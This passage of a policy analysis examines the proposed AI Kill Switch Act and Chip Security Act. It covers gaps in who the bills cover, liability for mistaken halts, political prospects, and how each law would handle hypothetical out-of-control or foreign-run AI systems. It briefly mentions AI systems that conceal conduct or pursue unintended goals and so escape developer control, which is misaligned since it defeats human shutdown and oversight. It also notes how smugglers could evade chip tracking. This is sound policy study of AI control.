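The bill's coverage depends on who runs a model and sells access to it, although supporters describe the bill as a duty on developers and in practice it would mainly bind the largest ones. Many cloud companies sell access to models that other companies developed, and the bill would cover any that earned enough from doing so. It probably would not cover a cloud company that only rents out chips, because the customer operates the model.

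The bill does not cover chip vendors. Its definition of an AI system includes "hardware," but only hardware that operates autonomously by using AI, which an accelerator by itself does not do. Nvidia would therefore have no duty to build an off switch. The bill would not halt the chips themselves either, since a company that shut down one model could use the same machines for another.

Two other omissions matter more for safety. A developer is not covered while it is training a new model or using a powerful model only inside the company, because it does not offer that model to anyone else. It might well lose control of the model at either stage.

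The bill also does little about stolen copies of a model. A thief would fall under it only by selling access and earning $500 million. The original developer would remain responsible for its own system but could not switch off a copy on someone else's computers. Developers that publish their weights could not switch off other people's copies either, though the Secretary would have to consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions. The Secretary could try to extend the definitions to chip operators or internal models through those updates. A court would then have to decide how far an agency may change a definition that Congress wrote.

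### Liability and compensation

The bill does not give immunity to a company that obeys or provide compensation for a mistaken halt. The immunity clauses in IEEPA and the DPA cover only orders under those laws, so a developer that shut down its model would have to rely on its contracts and on the general rule excusing companies that follow government orders.

This is a serious gap for the developer's customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses relying on a halted model would need a way to keep operating. Moving them to an earlier version, one of the graduated measures, would reduce the damage if that version is safe. The bill would help a company seeking compensation because an order that followed the statute would clearly count as authorized, so the government could not defend itself by arguing that the order was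 illegal. However, the company would still face the gold mine precedent.

### Support, opposition and prospects

Supporters argue that no law requires a developer to be able to stop its system. In the press release from Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wrote that Congress should act "before a crisis forces the question." Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the requirement to a car's brakes, arguing that companies able to stop their agents could deploy them more widely. The release also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Few people would oppose an off switch in the abstract, so the poll is weak evidence of support for this bill. Steinhauser's argument is stronger, because a company that waits until an emergency to look for the right controls may find it has none.

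Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, attacked the bill as a way for officials to shut down AI "on a whim." That overstates the power, since the Secretary must identify an incident and defend the order in court. But the concealment and unintended-goal provisions are so broad that an administration in a dispute with a developer could probably find some conduct to cite, and the order would stay in force while the two sides argued. A fixed expiry date and a minimum level of danger for a full shutdown would reduce the risk of abuse without slowing a real emergency order.

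Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI called the bill a great step but wrote that Congress must do more about the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. If it doesn't pass, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Its chances may then improve, because Democrats will hold the House majority and Lieu will be their caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. House Democrats elected him on November 18.

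A dispute over state laws could complicate any broader AI package. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevented states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but she had not released its text by the end of the month.

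### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smugglers and covers hardware, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

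The House and Senate versions of the Chip Security Act share an aim but differ in how much they demand. The Senate text, which PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes, would require built-in location verification within 180 days, before a covered chip is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. In July 2025, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended that deadline to one year.

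The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is even looser. It requires a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department could satisfy this with signals from the chip or with periodic inspections of the customer's building. Newsroom America also lists company attestations as an option. A vendor could comply through inspections or attestations alone, without gaining any new connection to its chips.

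Neither version of the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch. The Senate text goes further toward control of the hardware because it also covers additional mechanisms. Within a year, the Commerce and Defense Departments would assess methods such as tamper prevention and workload verification (checking what kind of computing a chip is doing). If the Secretary of Commerce found such measures appropriate, chips might have to include them within two years of the assessment. The Secretary would also review the need for new or different mechanisms each year for three years, starting two years after enactment. The House committee's bill also directs the Commerce Department to study additional methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

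Officials could use workload verification to learn that a chip abroad was training or running a large model, but they would still need a way to stop it. If the Senate bill's power to impose additional mechanisms became law, the department might argue that it covered an off switch. Vendors would reply that Congress had authorized a way to detect smuggling, and that a remote off switch on every exported chip was a much larger step that needed explicit authorization. The vendors would have the better argument unless the final text mentioned disabling chips.

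### The dispute over tracking chips

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it would protect the American lead in AI. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, smuggled chips are especially valuable to Chinese developers. The House committee approved the bill 42–0. Its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, argues that it supports the Trump administration's AI plan.

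Opponents also raise objections other than the chip industry's doubts about feasibility. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, opposed adding chip controls to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, arguing that lawmakers could protect American technology without harming the industry that makes it. Beijing denounced the proposed controls as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

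Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks the House version is too weak. Periodic inspections need not be a surprise, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors arrived. That objection is persuasive, though the department could make the inspections random. Rehman also criticizes the one-year deadline, but the department could act sooner.

By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law as part of the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, senators planned to add it and two other measures on chip exports to their version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three, and that Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chair, had given the last approval needed. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses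 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported more cautiously that Scott had signaled his support.

Negotiators had not released the final text by December 5, so it was unclear whether the Senate's additional mechanisms had survived. Late changes are possible. In 2025, Congress dropped a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense package after Nvidia lobbied against the act.

### Case A: a foreign-controlled system on rented chips

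The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to the basic version of Case A. The foreign controllers want the system to attack, so its conduct is intended and nobody has lost control. A foreign government would also be unlikely to sell access to the system, and the American operator would only be renting out chips.

The result would change if the foreign customer were using an American company's model through a hosted service. An attack that caused $100 million in damage would then be an incident the developer did not intend, and the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the account. An IEEPA order would still be better because the government would not have to wait for that much damage. The Chip Security Act would not help, since the chips never leave the United States.

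### Case B: an American company's own model

The AI Kill Switch Act would fill much of the gap in Case B. If the model was on the market and had earned enough to qualify, the Secretary could order the company to shut it down the same day without proving a foreign threat or a shortage of chips. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability would help most if the company wanted to stop the model, because the company would already have built and perhaps tested the controls. Within 180 days of enactment, CISA would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards.

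If the company denied that anything was wrong, the government would have to sue, and a judge could order the company to comply. The bill does not let officials enter the building and switch off the machines themselves, although they could inspect the building afterward. If the company had not yet released the model, the government would have to use the DPA instead.

### Case C: a copy on American chips abroad

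The foreign operator in Case C would be outside the AI Kill Switch Act unless it ran a large commercial service, and even then a fine would have little effect on a company with no American assets. The American developer could shut down only its own version.

The Chip Security Act could help officials find the chips. If the department required each chip to send signals, a signal from the wrong country would reveal a diversion, and Washington could ask the local government to act. A smuggler could respond by disconnecting the chips from the internet. Officials would then know the chips were missing but not where they were, and the copy could keep running on them. The requirement would also apply only to future shipments and transfers, so it would not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled.

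The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills in the defense package, could make a difference if the copy was running in a commercial data center. It would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and target Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in other countries. The remote-use provision would give the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access a firmer basis in statute and make it riskier for an operator in a third country to keep such a customer.
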